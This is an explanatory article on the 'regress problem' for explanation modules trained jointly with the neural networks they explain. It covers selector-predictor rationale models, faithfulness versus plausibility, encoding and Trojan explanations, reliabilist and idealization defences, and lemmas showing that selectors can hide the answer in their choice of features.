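# The regress problem for explanation modules trained jointly with the model they explain

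## What a jointly trained explanation module is

An explanation module is a part of a neural network that outputs an explanation of the network's answer. For example, a network that turns film reviews into star ratings might output "four stars" together with the two words that settled the rating. In many designs, the module and the part that produces the answer are trained together on the same examples. The regress problem is an objection to trusting the module's explanations. Critics argue that the module is one more learned function that nobody has checked, so its explanations need the same scrutiny as the answers. If the tool for that scrutiny is also a learned function, it may need scrutiny too.

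A neural network computes its output using a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training, a program runs an example through the network, measures how bad the output was as a single number, the loss, and shifts each parameter slightly to reduce the loss. The *predictor* is the part that outputs the answer, such as a class label or a rating. The *explainer* is the learned part that outputs an explanation of that answer. *Joint training* updates both at the same time on a shared loss, so that each adapts to the other. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, points out that the explainer's presence influences how the predictor trains, whereas an explainer fitted to a finished model has no effect on that model's answers.

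### The selector–predictor model

In a selector–predictor model the explainer is a selector. It picks part of the input, and the predictor receives only that part. Write the input as a list of d features, x = (x₁, …, x_d), which might be the words of a review, the pixels of an image or a patient's lab values. The selector computes a mask:

s = sel(x), where each sⱼ is 1 (keep the feature) or 0 (hide it).

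The predictor works from the masked input x ⊙ s, in which every feature has been multiplied by its mask entry, so that a hidden feature becomes zero:

ŷ = pred(x ⊙ s).

Training lowers the average, over all examples, of

loss = error(y, ŷ) + λ · (s₁ + … + s_d),

where y is the correct answer. The second term counts the selected features and charges λ for each. Without it the selector could keep the whole input and explain nothing. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a plain reading of λ for a similar formula: it is the amount of error one would accept in order to have one term fewer. At λ = 0.01, an extra feature earns its place only if it cuts the error by at least 0.01.

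Take Camburu's example of a five-word review, "The movie was very good", with a rating of four stars out of five, or 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Let the error be the squared difference between the predictor's output and 0.8, and let λ be 0.01. With made-up predictor outputs, four possible masks compare as follows.

| Words kept | Output | Squared error | Charge for words | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
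| all five | 0.8 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "very", "good" | 0.8 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| "good" | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| none | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |

The pair "very good" scores best. "Good" alone suggests a three-star rating, and adding "very" reduces the error by 0.04 while adding a penalty of 0.01. Including "movie" would add another 0.01 to the penalty without reducing the error. A person shown the two words would probably accept them as the reason for the rating.

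The training data consist of reviews and ratings, with no marks showing which words matter, so the selector's only feedback is the predictor's error plus the word count. This feedback is hard to use because a slight change to one of the selector's parameters usually leaves a keep-or-hide mask and the loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't show how to adjust the parameter. Designers therefore have the selector output a probability for each feature, draw the mask at random from those probabilities, and find some way to pass a training signal back through the draw. The early designs differ mostly in this last step.

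### The early designs

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained a selector and a predictor (which they called a "generator" and an "encoder") on beer reviews from the BeerAdvocate website. They added a second penalty to the loss above for each switch between kept and hidden words, which favours phrases over scattered words. To train the selector, they sampled masks, computed the loss for each, and made the low-loss masks more probable. They then checked the selections against about 1,000 reviews whose sentences people had labelled by topic. When the model predicted the rating for a beer's appearance, it kept 14% of the words, and 96% of those were in sentences about appearance. For a competing model that weighted words by attention, a learned measure of relevance, the figure was 81%.

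Two years later, *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced L2X, a method for finding which features an already trained model's answers depend on. L2X replaces the random draw with a smooth approximation during training. This requires the user to fix the number of selected features in advance, the same for every input. One test used a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. L2X picked ten words from each review, which averaged 231 words. Given only those ten words, with the rest blanked out, the network produced the same classification as it had for the full review more than 90% of the time.

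*INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and Schaar, 2019) lets the number of selected features vary from one input to the next. It uses a training method from reinforcement learning and adds a third network, the baseline. According to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), the baseline predicts the answer from the full input, mainly to reduce noise in the selector's training signal.

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) keeps the selector, the predictor and a loss of the same form. Its mask takes values between 0 and 1 and mixes each feature with a random replacement value in that proportion. No step is all-or-nothing, so gradients can pass through the whole model.

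### Where the explanation sits

The predictor is designed to receive information about the review only through the selected words. Similarly, a network with a concept layer first scores concepts that people can name, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then computes its answer from those scores.

An explanation can also come from a side head. The network's earlier layers turn the input into an internal representation, from which one set of final layers produces the answer and another set, the side head, produces the explanation. Training either head also changes the shared layers, but an engineer could delete the side head after training without changing any answer. This arrangement suits explanations in sentences. Camburu's list of models with built-in explainers includes a self-driving system by Kim and colleagues, which pairs a vehicle controller with a text generator. The generator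 might produce a sentence saying that the car is moving back into the left lane because a school bus ahead is stopping. Explainers like this usually learn from sentences that people wrote, so their training also pushes them towards what a person would say. In *Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Rodis, Sardianos and colleagues (2023) distinguish "introspective" explanations, which concern a model's internal logic, from "justification" explanations, which put its predictions in human-friendly terms. They classify text that accompanies an image classifier's output as justification.

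The explainer can also be added after the predictor has been trained and frozen. LIME, a widely used method, takes one input, runs many altered copies of it through the frozen model, and fits a simple linear formula to the outputs. The explainer can also be a neural network. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) compares the joint model of Lei and colleagues with a baseline that has the same kinds of parts but a different training schedule. In the baseline, a predictor first trains on full texts. It then stays fixed while two selectors, one for each class, learn to pick the words that raise the predictor's score for their class.

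An explainer is jointly trained if the predictor was still changing while the explainer learned. Selectors, concept layers and side heads usually meet this definition. An explainer for a frozen model does not, and neither does a side head added to frozen layers. A module's position on the path doesn't determine whether it is jointly trained, since a designer can finish training the predictor before training the selector.

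L2X is hard to classify because it involves two predictors. The model the user wants explained stays frozen, but L2X trains its selector together with a stand-in that learns to reproduce the frozen model's outputs from the selected features alone. Camburu classifies L2X as an after-the-fact method, with the frozen model in mind. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, have the stand-in in mind and group L2X with INVASE as a joint method. The joint grouping matters more for the regress problem, because the selector and the stand-in can adapt to each other even though the original model is frozen. INVASE doesn't have this ambiguity. Its predictor learns from the true labels, so *Explaining by Removing* treats that predictor as the model being explained.

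### Faithfulness, plausibility and audit

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes the way the model reached its answer. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that an explanation can convince whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was right. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call it dangerous to conflate the two. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they would trust the nicer-looking explanations, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model worked. They also imagine a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending along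 with an explanation, where a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

By this standard, the 96% that Lei and colleagues reported measures plausibility because it reflects agreement with human labels. The L2X result on ten-word reviews comes closer to measuring faithfulness because the test runs the words through the model itself.

An *audit* of an explainer checks how faithful its outputs are, using evidence other than how convincing they look. An audit of a predictor checks whether its answers are right and whether it gets them in an acceptable way. Jacovi and Goldberg give two rules for auditing an explainer. The audit should not rely on human opinion of the explanation's quality, because a person who could judge faithfulness by eye would already understand the model. It also should not rely on human-provided correct answers, because a wrong prediction needs a faithful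 explanation as much as a right one does.

In *This Reads Like That*, Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2023) ran a small test of the 2016 design of Lei and colleagues, using film reviews. When they gave the model only the selected words, the probability it assigned to its chosen class fell by 5.8 percentage points on average, so those words were nearly sufficient. When they deleted the selected words instead, the probability fell by only 19 points. The same deletion lowered the probability by 53 points in their own model, which compares a review with typical examples from the training data. They conclude that only their method displays the full set of words behind a prediction. That conclusion may be premature, because reviewers repeat themselves and a selector that loses one negative phrase can often find another.

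### Why designers wanted explanations built in

One attraction was speed, since Chen and colleagues note that LIME and a related method, Kernel SHAP, need thousands of runs of the original model for each explanation, while a trained selector needs a single pass. A selector–predictor model produces its explanation before its answer. Building in the explanation also didn't seem to hurt performance much. Camburu cites Lei and colleagues' finding that adding a selector did not hurt performance on sentiment analysis, and a case in commonsense question answering where training on human explanations improved it.

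The bigger attraction was that a built-in explanation is not a separate approximation of a finished model, and Rudin's criticism of such approximations was influential. She objects to fitting a second model to explain a black box, meaning a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. She argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original everywhere, one could use it instead of the original. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, then 10% of the explanations are wrong, and the user can't tell which ones.

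An explanation model can match the original model's outputs and still misdescribe how the original produces them. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so an explanation model could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule about race, which the original never uses. Engineers also have two models to troubleshoot when something goes wrong.

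Jacovi and Goldberg agree that an explanation that approximates a model loses information and will fail on some inputs. But they conclude only that researchers should measure how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs, and ask whether that is good enough for the use at hand. The 90% argument is strongest in the cases Rudin writes about, where one bad explanation can deprive someone of their liberty.

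Rudin's remedy is a model whose form people can follow from the start. For images, she points to networks with a prototype layer, which compare parts of a photograph with stored parts of training images (this head looks like that sparrow's head) and add up the similarities to get the class. The computation itself is the explanation. A selector–predictor model explains less. It shows which words the predictor receives but, as Fanconi and colleagues observe, not how the predictor combines them. Rudin has the same complaint about saliency maps, which highlight the image regions that matter to a classifier. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on one photograph of a dog. A selector–predictor model also still has two learned parts to troubleshoot.

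## The argument that the explainer needs the same audit as the model

A selector, like a predictor, learns its behaviour from training. Critics base a six-premise argument on that fact and on what the training rewards.

1. The explanation is the output of a learned function.
2. Training rewards accurate predictions and short explanations. It does not reward truth about how the model reached its answer.
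3. Explainers that differ in faithfulness can earn the same training score.
4. A good score therefore does not show which of these explainers the training produced.
5. To find out, someone has to understand how the explainer works or test its outputs with a further instrument.
6. That instrument is often a learned function too.

The weaker conclusion, the *same-audit claim*, is that an explainer's outputs need checking to the same standard as the model's. It rests on premises 1 to 4 and the assumption, which hardly anyone disputes, that a predictor needs an audit because it is learned and its score does not show how it works. The stronger conclusion, the *regress claim*, is that every check uses another unverified function, so the checking never ends. It requires all six premises, with "often" in premise 6 changed to "always", and the further assumption that an unverified instrument cannot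 support any confidence at all. A person can therefore accept that explainers need audits and still deny that the auditing never ends.

Premise 2 is evident from the loss. In a selector–predictor model, the loss contains the predictor's error, a penalty for each word the selector keeps and, in some designs, a penalty for scattered selections. None of these terms measures faithfulness. Training on human-written explanations adds a term that rewards only plausibility.

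In one respect an explainer is harder to audit than a predictor. Engineers can test a predictor by holding back some labelled reviews and counting how many ratings it gets right, but nobody has a list of the true explanations for a neural network's answers. Asking users doesn't solve this problem. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as genuine ones.

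### A selector with a classifier inside it

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest statement of the argument. It describes a model that sorts texts into positive and negative. An engineer first trains an ordinary classifier that reads the whole text and that nobody can interpret. The engineer then writes a selector that runs this classifier and keeps the first word of the text if the result is positive, or the first two if it is negative. Last, the engineer trains a predictor to reproduce the classifier's result from the selected words.

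The predictor only has to count the words the explainer selects. If a positive review begins "The movie was very good", the explainer passes on only "The", and the predictor outputs "positive" because it received one word. If a negative review begins "The plot makes no sense", the explainer passes on "The plot", and the predictor outputs "negative" because it received two. The model should be as accurate as the classifier hidden in the explainer. The selected words are the only text the predictor receives, but they don't show why the review was classified as positive or negative.

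This selector can achieve a lower training loss than one that picks words for their content. Suppose the loss adds 0.01 per selected word and half the reviews are positive. The counting scheme keeps 1.5 words on average, for a penalty of 0.015. A selector that picks two informative words from each review has a penalty of 0.02, and its predictor sees only those two words, whereas the counting scheme's hidden classifier reads the whole review. Researchers use the term *encoding* when the choice of features conveys information about the answer beyond what the features' values reveal. Jethani and colleagues proved that encoding can be optimal for the joint objective.

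Anyone who looked at a few outputs would catch the word-counting trick, so Zheng and colleagues describe a version that is harder to detect. The selector still runs the hidden classifier, but now it keeps the three most positive words if the result is positive and the three most negative if it is negative. For a review that praises the acting and complains about the plot, the user might see three positive words and a positive verdict, but not how the classifier weighed the praise against the complaints. An engineer can then train a single network to imitate the classifier and the selector together, leaving no separate classifier to find. The result has the same parts as any other selector–predictor model. Zheng and colleagues argue that a flexible enough selector could learn the same arrangement in ordinary training, without anyone building it.

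Joint training matters more for the crude version than for the disguised one. A predictor trained on full reviews and then frozen would not have learned to treat one word as praise and two as criticism. It has to train on the selector's output to learn that code. The three-word disguise would also work on a frozen predictor, since words like "dull" and "tedious" push almost any sentiment classifier in the same direction.

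Zheng and colleagues compare the selected words with an image embedding. The second-to-last layer of an image classifier turns a photograph into a list of numbers, the embedding, and a simple final layer computes the class from it. Similar pictures get similar embeddings, so the numbers carry meaning, but researchers rarely offer the embedding as an explanation of the class because the layers that produce it are a black box. Selected words play the same role in a selector–predictor model. Fanconi and colleagues concede a similar limitation in their own network, where the comparison with typical examples can be inspected but a black-box encoder produces the numbers it compares.

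Designers already accept that the predictor is a black box. Zheng and colleagues ask what is interpretable about the model if the selector is one too. The best answer is the message that passes between the two parts. Unlike an embedding, the message is readable, but the user can't see how one network composed it or what the other does with it. The message therefore shows what data passed between the networks, but not why the model gave its answer.

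### Trojan explanations and dominant selectors

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* had described two such failures a year earlier. A *Trojan explanation* carries information in a way that its reader would not expect. The pattern of kept and hidden positions might reveal the class by itself, as in the word-counting scheme. The selector might also encode the class in arbitrary features of the kept text, such as commas for one class and full stops for another. Or it might send nothing that points to any class, which the predictor might take to mean a default class.

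Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether this can happen in trained models by training a separate network to guess a model's prediction from the mask alone, without the words. They tried it on the jointly trained design of Lei and colleagues and on FRESH, a later design that trains the selector and predictor one after the other.

| Data | Random guess | Lei and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 50.0 | 69.1 | 54.2 |
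| SST-2 (film reviews) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 52.2 |
| Elec (product reviews) | 50.0 | 60.8 | 58.4 |
| AG News (four topics) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 35.4 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 33.3 | 33.5 | 38.9 |

On most of the data, the mask reveals part of the answer, and it reveals more in the jointly trained model. A further test on IMDB used counts of punctuation marks, capital letters and words to predict the model's output. Counts from the selected text scored 57.8 for the joint model, compared with 51.2 for counts from the full text.

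Jacovi and Goldberg note that none of this proves the predictor uses the signal. A selector that doesn't encode the answer could also produce informative masks, for example if angry reviewers put their opinions at the start and contented ones at the end. Another of their results suggests that the selectors in the models they tested don't pass on the whole answer. With a perfect hidden classifier, the joint model would lose no accuracy, yet it made 22% more errors on IMDB than a comparable model that read the full text, and 33% more on AG News. Some leakage still looks likely in these models.

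In a model with a *dominant selector*, the predictor responds normally to the words the selector keeps, but the selector has already determined the answer on other grounds. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and adds that the writer was "only disappointed" that it was so short. Suppose the model wrongly rates the review as negative because "Iran" is associated with negative reviews in its training data, so that replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would make the rating positive. Suppose also that the selector learned from human explanations, in which people avoid giving a country's name as a reason for disliking something. Its training then favors passing on "disappointed" instead of "Iran".

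On its own, "disappointed" is a weaker clue than "Iran", since reviewers also write "not disappointed". But if the selector keeps "disappointed" only after "Iran" has led it towards a negative rating, the word predicts that rating as well as "Iran" does. The predictor learns to rely on it, and the accuracy looks fine. A developer who reads the explanation will conclude that the model overreacts to "disappointed", try to fix that, and leave the bias in place.

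In a second invented case, a model takes a long, mixed review of a book holder, keeps only the word "nice", and predicts a positive rating. The review also mentions a high price and clamps that fall off. A customer can't tell from the explanation whether those complaints affected the prediction, because the selector processed the whole review before choosing "nice".

Many researchers count a selection as faithful if the predictor provably received no other text. Trojan explanations meet this standard, but they are not faithful in the fuller sense of accurately describing how the whole model, including the selector, reached its answer. To fix this, Jacovi and Goldberg would have the model predict first and then select supporting evidence, an order they call predict-select-verify, whereas Zheng and colleagues want selection to come first, using a selector that people understand.

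### What happens when a synonym changes the explanation

To find out how well people can understand a selector, Zheng and colleagues trained two models on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of 11,855 sentences from film reviews with five grades from strongly negative to strongly positive. One, designed by Lei and colleagues, either keeps or hides each word. The other, by Bastings and colleagues, gives each word a weight between 0 and 1. Both kept a little under a quarter of the words. The weighting model was right 47% of the time and the keep-or-hide model 43%.

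They then changed one noun, verb or adjective at a time. They used a language model to propose 30 words that would fit the sentence, and a dictionary of synonyms to rule out those with a different meaning. For example, "a piece of action moviemaking" became "a slice of action moviemaking". Graduate students checked 100 of the swaps. They judged that 91 left the sentiment unchanged, and that in all 91 the original selection would still support the prediction.

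Zheng and colleagues looked only at word swaps that left the model's answer unchanged. Even so, the selection changed in about 34% of cases for the weighting model and 23% for the keep-or-hide model. In the keep-or-hide model, 78% of the changes were at the swapped word itself. In the weighting model, only 30% were there, and the rest were at other words, often five or more places away.

A small user study followed, in which graduate students who knew machine learning saw ten real examples of selections before and after a swap. They then tried to tell the model's real selections from mismatched ones in 20 new cases, and got 45 of 80 answers right. Guessing would average 40 and reach 45 or more about one time in six. The students evidently learned little from the ten examples, although 80 answers are too few to rule out a modest skill.

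These results support the claim that the selectors are hard to understand, but they don't prove that the explanations are unfaithful. If swapping in a synonym changes which words the predictor receives, a truthful report of those words must change too. Because reviews are repetitive, a tiny change in the input can make the selector switch from one sufficient set of words to another. The students' check also suggests that about one swap in eleven may have slightly changed the sentiment.

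Stability doesn't prove faithfulness either. The selector that keeps one word for positive and two for negative would pass the synonym test, because it keeps the same positions as long as the hidden classifier's result stays the same. Zheng and colleagues would have recorded no change. The worst explainer can therefore get the best score on this kind of test. Instability, in turn, would help hide a subtle cue, because nobody would notice it in a selector whose choices shift for no visible reason.

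### From one audit to an endless series

The argument so far supports giving the explainer the same audit as the model. Afroogh and colleagues go further. In what they call the "Proxy Model Paradox", they argue that a second model used to explain the first needs a third to explain it, and the third needs a fourth. Their paper covers only explainers added after the main model has been trained, but the same regress applies to a jointly trained selector, because it is also a learned model whose faithfulness nobody has established.

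Much as Rudin does, they reason from their definitions that a black box with a completely faithful and understandable explanation would no longer be a black box. So any explanation model is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. But "unknown" covers both an explainer that nobody has ever tested and one that has passed a thousand well-chosen tests. The regress claim holds only if both are equally worthless, and there are three lines of objection to that assumption.

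### Explanations as useful idealizations

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) defends explainers that are known to be inaccurate. He answers what he calls the rationalization objection, which says that an explanation model probably gives no significant understanding of the original model if it computes a different function and matches the original imperfectly. Fleisher grants that explanation models have both defects but rejects the conclusion, because scientific models have the same defects and still give understanding. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they did not interact, and one model of why vampire bats share food assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, yet people learn something true about gases and bats from them.

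He lists three signs that a false statement in a model is a helpful idealization. It makes the model simple enough to grasp, it marks what doesn't matter by giving it an obviously false value such as zero, and it directs attention to one causal pattern among many. LIME, which fits a simple linear formula around one input, shows all three. It replaces a huge network with a short sum, greys out the regions of a photograph that made little difference, and focuses on small changes to the input.

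If Fleisher is right, an explainer doesn't have to match its model perfectly, and the instrument that checks the explainer doesn't have to be perfect either. This removes one reason for the regress, the idea that a flaw at any level invalidates everything above it.

The defence doesn't carry over easily to jointly trained selectors, because nobody chose the word-counting code and its users don't know about it, whereas LIME's simplifications are deliberate and its users know that the formula is linear. Yet a selector that uses the code would show at least two of Fleisher's signs, because its explanations are short and it blanks out every word it treats as unimportant. It lacks a true causal pattern, since exchanging "The" for "A" would change nothing. Fleisher says the signs are fallible evidence and count only for a model that also succeeds in its predictions. That requirement is itself an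 audit, so his view doesn't refute the same-audit claim. He also concedes that well-supported uses of current methods may be rare, because LIME and the related method SHAP can name different features for the same decision, and some methods are easy to fool on purpose.

### Trust earned by a record

People trust many instruments that they can't see into. *Reliabilism*, a theory of knowledge associated with the philosopher Alvin Goldman, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can say why the process works. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. If the machine is reliable, a good cup today makes a good cup tomorrow more likely, and the drinker doesn't need to open the machine to trust it.

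Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, apply the idea to computer simulations, which run through far more steps than any person could follow. Researchers may believe the results, they argue, if the simulation is a reliable process. They list four sources of evidence that it is:

- verification and validation, which compare the program with its mathematics and its results with measurements
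- robustness analysis, which looks for results that recur across quite different models
- a history of successes and failures
- expert knowledge

Durán and Formanek regard expert knowledge alone as a weak source because it can be idiosyncratic. They regard verification and validation as stronger sources because they rest on mathematics.

In Goldman's original theory, the regress stops at once because nobody has to justify a reliable process. Durán and Formanek object that this can't explain why scientists bother to verify their methods. A simulation of housing segregation, for instance, is worthless if the numbers that set its starting positions aren't random. So they allow a researcher to rely on a simulation without following its steps, but ask for reasons to think the verification procedure is reliable, and then for reasons to trust whatever supports that procedure. The result is a chain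 of reliable processes, and they admit that they can't say where it ends.

Durán and others have since applied the account to machine learning. *Transparent AI*, a commentary on their work in medicine, reports their view that adding an algorithm to make a black box intelligible can't fully overcome the black box's opacity. The added algorithm may be just as opaque, which is premise 6. Reliabilists can therefore use the regress to support their position, because it troubles people who demand insight at every level, and reliabilists have dropped that demand. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) presents the approach as an "externalist" theory of algorithms, meaning that facts the believer has no access to may justify a belief.

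Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, separates three things that people want from computational reliabilism: a way around opacity, a justification for believing that computational processes are reliable, and reassurance that trust in computational methods is possible. Only the justification helps with the regress, and it is hard to obtain for an explainer. A weather simulation's record comes from checking its output against the weather, and a predictor's from checking its output against labels. The word-counting model would have an excellent record of correct predictions, which would justify belief in its answers but not in its explanations.

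An explainer needs its own track record on cases where someone already knows how the model reached its answer. Engineers can create such cases by planting a clue in the training data and confirming that the model depends on it. That record covers only planted clues, so a doctor who wants to rely on the explainer has to judge whether real cases are similar enough. Reliabilism supports trusting an explainer only after such testing, which most explainers whose only qualification is a low training loss have not had.

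### Checking can be easier than producing

It is hard to find the two prime factors of a large number but easy to check them by multiplying. The person checking doesn't need to know how the factors were found, or trust whoever found them. If explanations are like this, each check can be simpler than the thing it checks, and the series of checks soon reaches something that nobody needs to audit.

Some claims about explanations can be checked without a learned judge. Suppose an explainer attributes a review's four-star rating to the words "very good". An auditor can replace those words with others in the same positions and run the predictor again. If the rating stays at four stars, the words didn't matter. This check takes one pass through the predictor and a comparison of two numbers.

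Other claims are harder to check. One counterexample can expose a bad explanation, but no single run can show that a selector never makes a hidden decision. Zheng and colleagues raise another problem against a procedure of Jacovi and Goldberg's that uses altered texts. A sentence with words blanked out may be unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model's output may be arbitrary, and the auditor can then check the number easily without knowing what it means.

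Checking can also be slow simply because there is so much to check. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, calculates that fifty people working eight hours a day would need nearly 300 days to check the labels of ImageNet, a standard collection of 14 million images, at 30 seconds each. A single label is trivial to check, yet researchers used the collection for years before anyone uncovered the racist and abusive labels in it.

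### Harmful and harmless regresses

A regress is harmful when each level's only support comes from the next. For example, if every lender in a chain has to borrow the money before lending it, no loan is ever made, however long the chain. A regress is harmless if each level has some support of its own, or leaves less to be taken on trust than the one before.

The word-counting code shows how little can be left to audit. Each model that Zheng and colleagues trained has about 7.3 million parameters, far too many for anyone to read, but an auditor can look for this code with a four-cell table of the number of words the selector kept (one or two) against the predicted class (positive or negative). If nearly all the cases fall into two diagonally opposite cells, the word count reveals the predicted class. Anyone can verify the table by counting, so the regress ends there.

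The table finds only the code that the auditor thought of, and Jacovi and Goldberg point out that there is no limit to the possible codes. A network like the one they trained on the masks can pick up patterns that nobody named in advance. That network is a learned instrument, so premise 6 applies to it, but a positive result requires less trust in the network than a negative one. If it predicts the model's answers well above chance on reviews it has not seen before, then the masks carry information about the answers, however the network works inside. If it fails, the masks may contain no code, or the network may have been too weak to find it, so how much a negative result can be trusted depends on how well the network detects codes.

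An extra check adds less if it misses the same misleading explanations as the earlier ones. If 20 of every 100 explanations are misleading and a check misses one in ten of those, two get through. A second check with the same miss rate, whose failures are independent of the first's, reduces this to 0.2 per 100, or one in 500. This gain doesn't require either check to be perfectly verified, and a user can stop adding checks when the remaining risk is small enough for the purpose.

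Sarkar observes that explanation has no stopping rule of its own, so when to stop is a practical decision. In his example, an employee explains that she was late because her bus was cancelled, and usually nobody asks for more. If more depended on her answer, her manager could check with the bus company, which wouldn't involve examining how her mind works.

The arithmetic fails if the second check misses exactly what the first one missed. Then two misleading explanations in every 100 still get through, and adding more checks of the same kind won't change that. Joint training makes this harmful case more likely because a checker trained with an explainer can adapt to the explainer's habits, including the misleading ones, and pass the explanations it was supposed to catch.

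## How a selected explanation can carry a hidden answer

Zheng and colleagues built their word-counting selector by hand, so it doesn't show what training would favour. Jethani and colleagues addressed that question by studying which selector–predictor pair would score best on the joint objective. In many cases, the selector in the best pair works out the answer and encodes it in its choice of features. A misleading explainer can therefore score better in training than a faithful one. The regress argument requires only that the two can score equally well.

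### One feature is enough to name the class

Their first lemma rests on four assumptions:

- The input fully determines the label, so the same input never appears with two different labels.
- There are at least as many features, d, as classes, K.
- Each extra feature that the selector keeps adds something to the loss, however little.
- The model replaces every hidden feature with a marker that no real value can equal, so the predictor can always tell which features are hidden.

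The error is −log p, where p is the probability the predictor gives the correct class. It is zero when the predictor is certain and right, and positive otherwise. According to *Lemma 1*, the pair with the lowest loss selects at most one feature for any input.

1. Assign each class a feature of its own: feature 1 stands for class 1, feature 2 for class 2, and so on. There are enough features because K is no larger than d.
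2. Let the selector work out the class from the full input, which is possible because the input determines the label. It then keeps only the feature assigned to that class.
3. Let the predictor check which feature it received, ignore the value, and give the matching class a probability of 1. The error is now zero, and no pair can do better.
4. Take any rival pair that keeps two or more features for some inputs. Leave it alone where it keeps nothing, and switch to the code everywhere else. The error can't rise, because the code's error is zero. The charge for features can't rise either, and it falls wherever the rival kept two or more. The rival therefore didn't have the lowest loss.

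The argument works for any positive penalty and any features. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per feature, and a selector that picks informative pixels needs 20 of them to show which digit an image contains. Its loss is 0.20 even with perfect predictions, while a selector that encodes the digit in its choice of pixels has a loss of at most 0.01. The lemma requires a selector flexible enough to classify the input by itself, and designers usually make the selector a neural network at least about as powerful as the predictor.

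The location of a single pixel can carry more than enough information to identify a handwritten digit. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 in all. A choice among n options can carry up to log₂ n bits, so choosing one pixel can carry up to about 9.6 bits, while identifying one of ten digits takes only about 3.3. The pixel's location could even encode two digits, which have 100 combinations, but not three, which have 1,000.

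Jethani and colleagues trained L2X on 60,000 of these images. They tried limits from 1 to 200 pixels per image and kept the smallest that brought accuracy within 5% of a model that sees the whole image. That limit was one pixel, from which the predictor named the right digit 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for the full-image model.

A user of the L2X model would see an accurate classifier and one highlighted pixel. A single pixel shows almost nothing about the shape of a digit, so the selector must have classified the image itself and encoded the result in the pixel's location. EVAL-X, a separate model trained to classify digits from random sets of pixels, was right only 11.4% of the time on the same selections, which is close to guessing.

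### When labels are partly random

In real data, the input often doesn't fully determine the label. For example, two patients with identical records can have different outcomes. A good predictor therefore has to output probabilities, and a selector that hides the answer in its selection has to pass on a list of probabilities instead of a class.

Another lemma, in the paper's appendix, covers this case by counting masks. With d features, one mask keeps nothing, d masks keep one feature, d(d − 1)/2 keep two, and so on. Suppose the selector must be able to send N different lists of probabilities. If at least N masks keep J features or fewer, then some selector–predictor pair can send the right list for every input without ever keeping more than J features.

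For an MNIST image, 785 masks keep at most one pixel and 307,721 keep at most two. Even a small table with 11 features has 12 masks that keep at most one feature, 67 that keep at most two, and 232 that keep at most three. The choice among those 232 masks can encode the probability of a yes-or-no outcome to the nearest percentage point, which takes 101 different messages.

This result is weaker than Lemma 1 because it shows only that such a code exists. If two informative features are enough for a good prediction, a code that often needs three may use more features than an honest selection. Codes have the largest advantage where an honest selection would need many features, as with images and long texts.

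### Features that decide which rule applies

Lemma 2 concerns a subtler omission. In Jethani and colleagues' example, an input has eleven features. The label depends on features 1 to 8 if feature 11 is zero or more, and on features 4 to 10 if it is negative. Feature 11 matters for every input, but only because it determines which rule applies. They call it a control flow feature.

Compare a selector that keeps everything the label depends on with one that leaves out feature 11.

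| | Complete selection | Without feature 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 11 is zero or more | 9 features | 8 features |
| Feature 11 is negative | 8 features | 7 features |

The predictor is just as accurate with the selector in the second column. It receives features 1 to 3 only under the first rule, so it can tell which rule to use from the set of features alone. The second selector has a lower loss because it is penalized for one feature fewer on every input.

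Lemma 2 requires each rule to use a different set of features, and the deciding feature must not appear in the rule it selects. The input doesn't have to determine the label, because each rule can output probabilities. The proof compares only these two selectors. It shows that the complete selection is never the best, but a third selector with a more compact code might do better than both.

Jethani and colleagues illustrate why the omission matters with a medical example, which they did not test on patients. Doctors measure troponin, a marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. If the level is abnormal, an image of the heart is most informative about the patient's risk of dying. If it is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more informative. A jointly trained selector could show the heart image for one patient and the X-ray for another, and never show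 troponin. The doctor would see relevant evidence each time but not learn why the model used different evidence for the two patients.

The requirement that each rule use different features is unnecessary. Ellinson and colleagues proved a more general theorem about switch features, which affect the label only through the range their value falls in. In one example, a shop sells ice cream only on days of at least 25°C. The selector can show the temperature on warm days and hide it on cold ones, and the predictor can learn that a hidden temperature means a cold day. If 70% of days are cold, then on those days the explanation will omit the only feature that matters, with no loss of accuracy. In general, some code outperforms the intended solution and hides the switch feature as often as its most common range occurs.

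### A definition that covers all these codes

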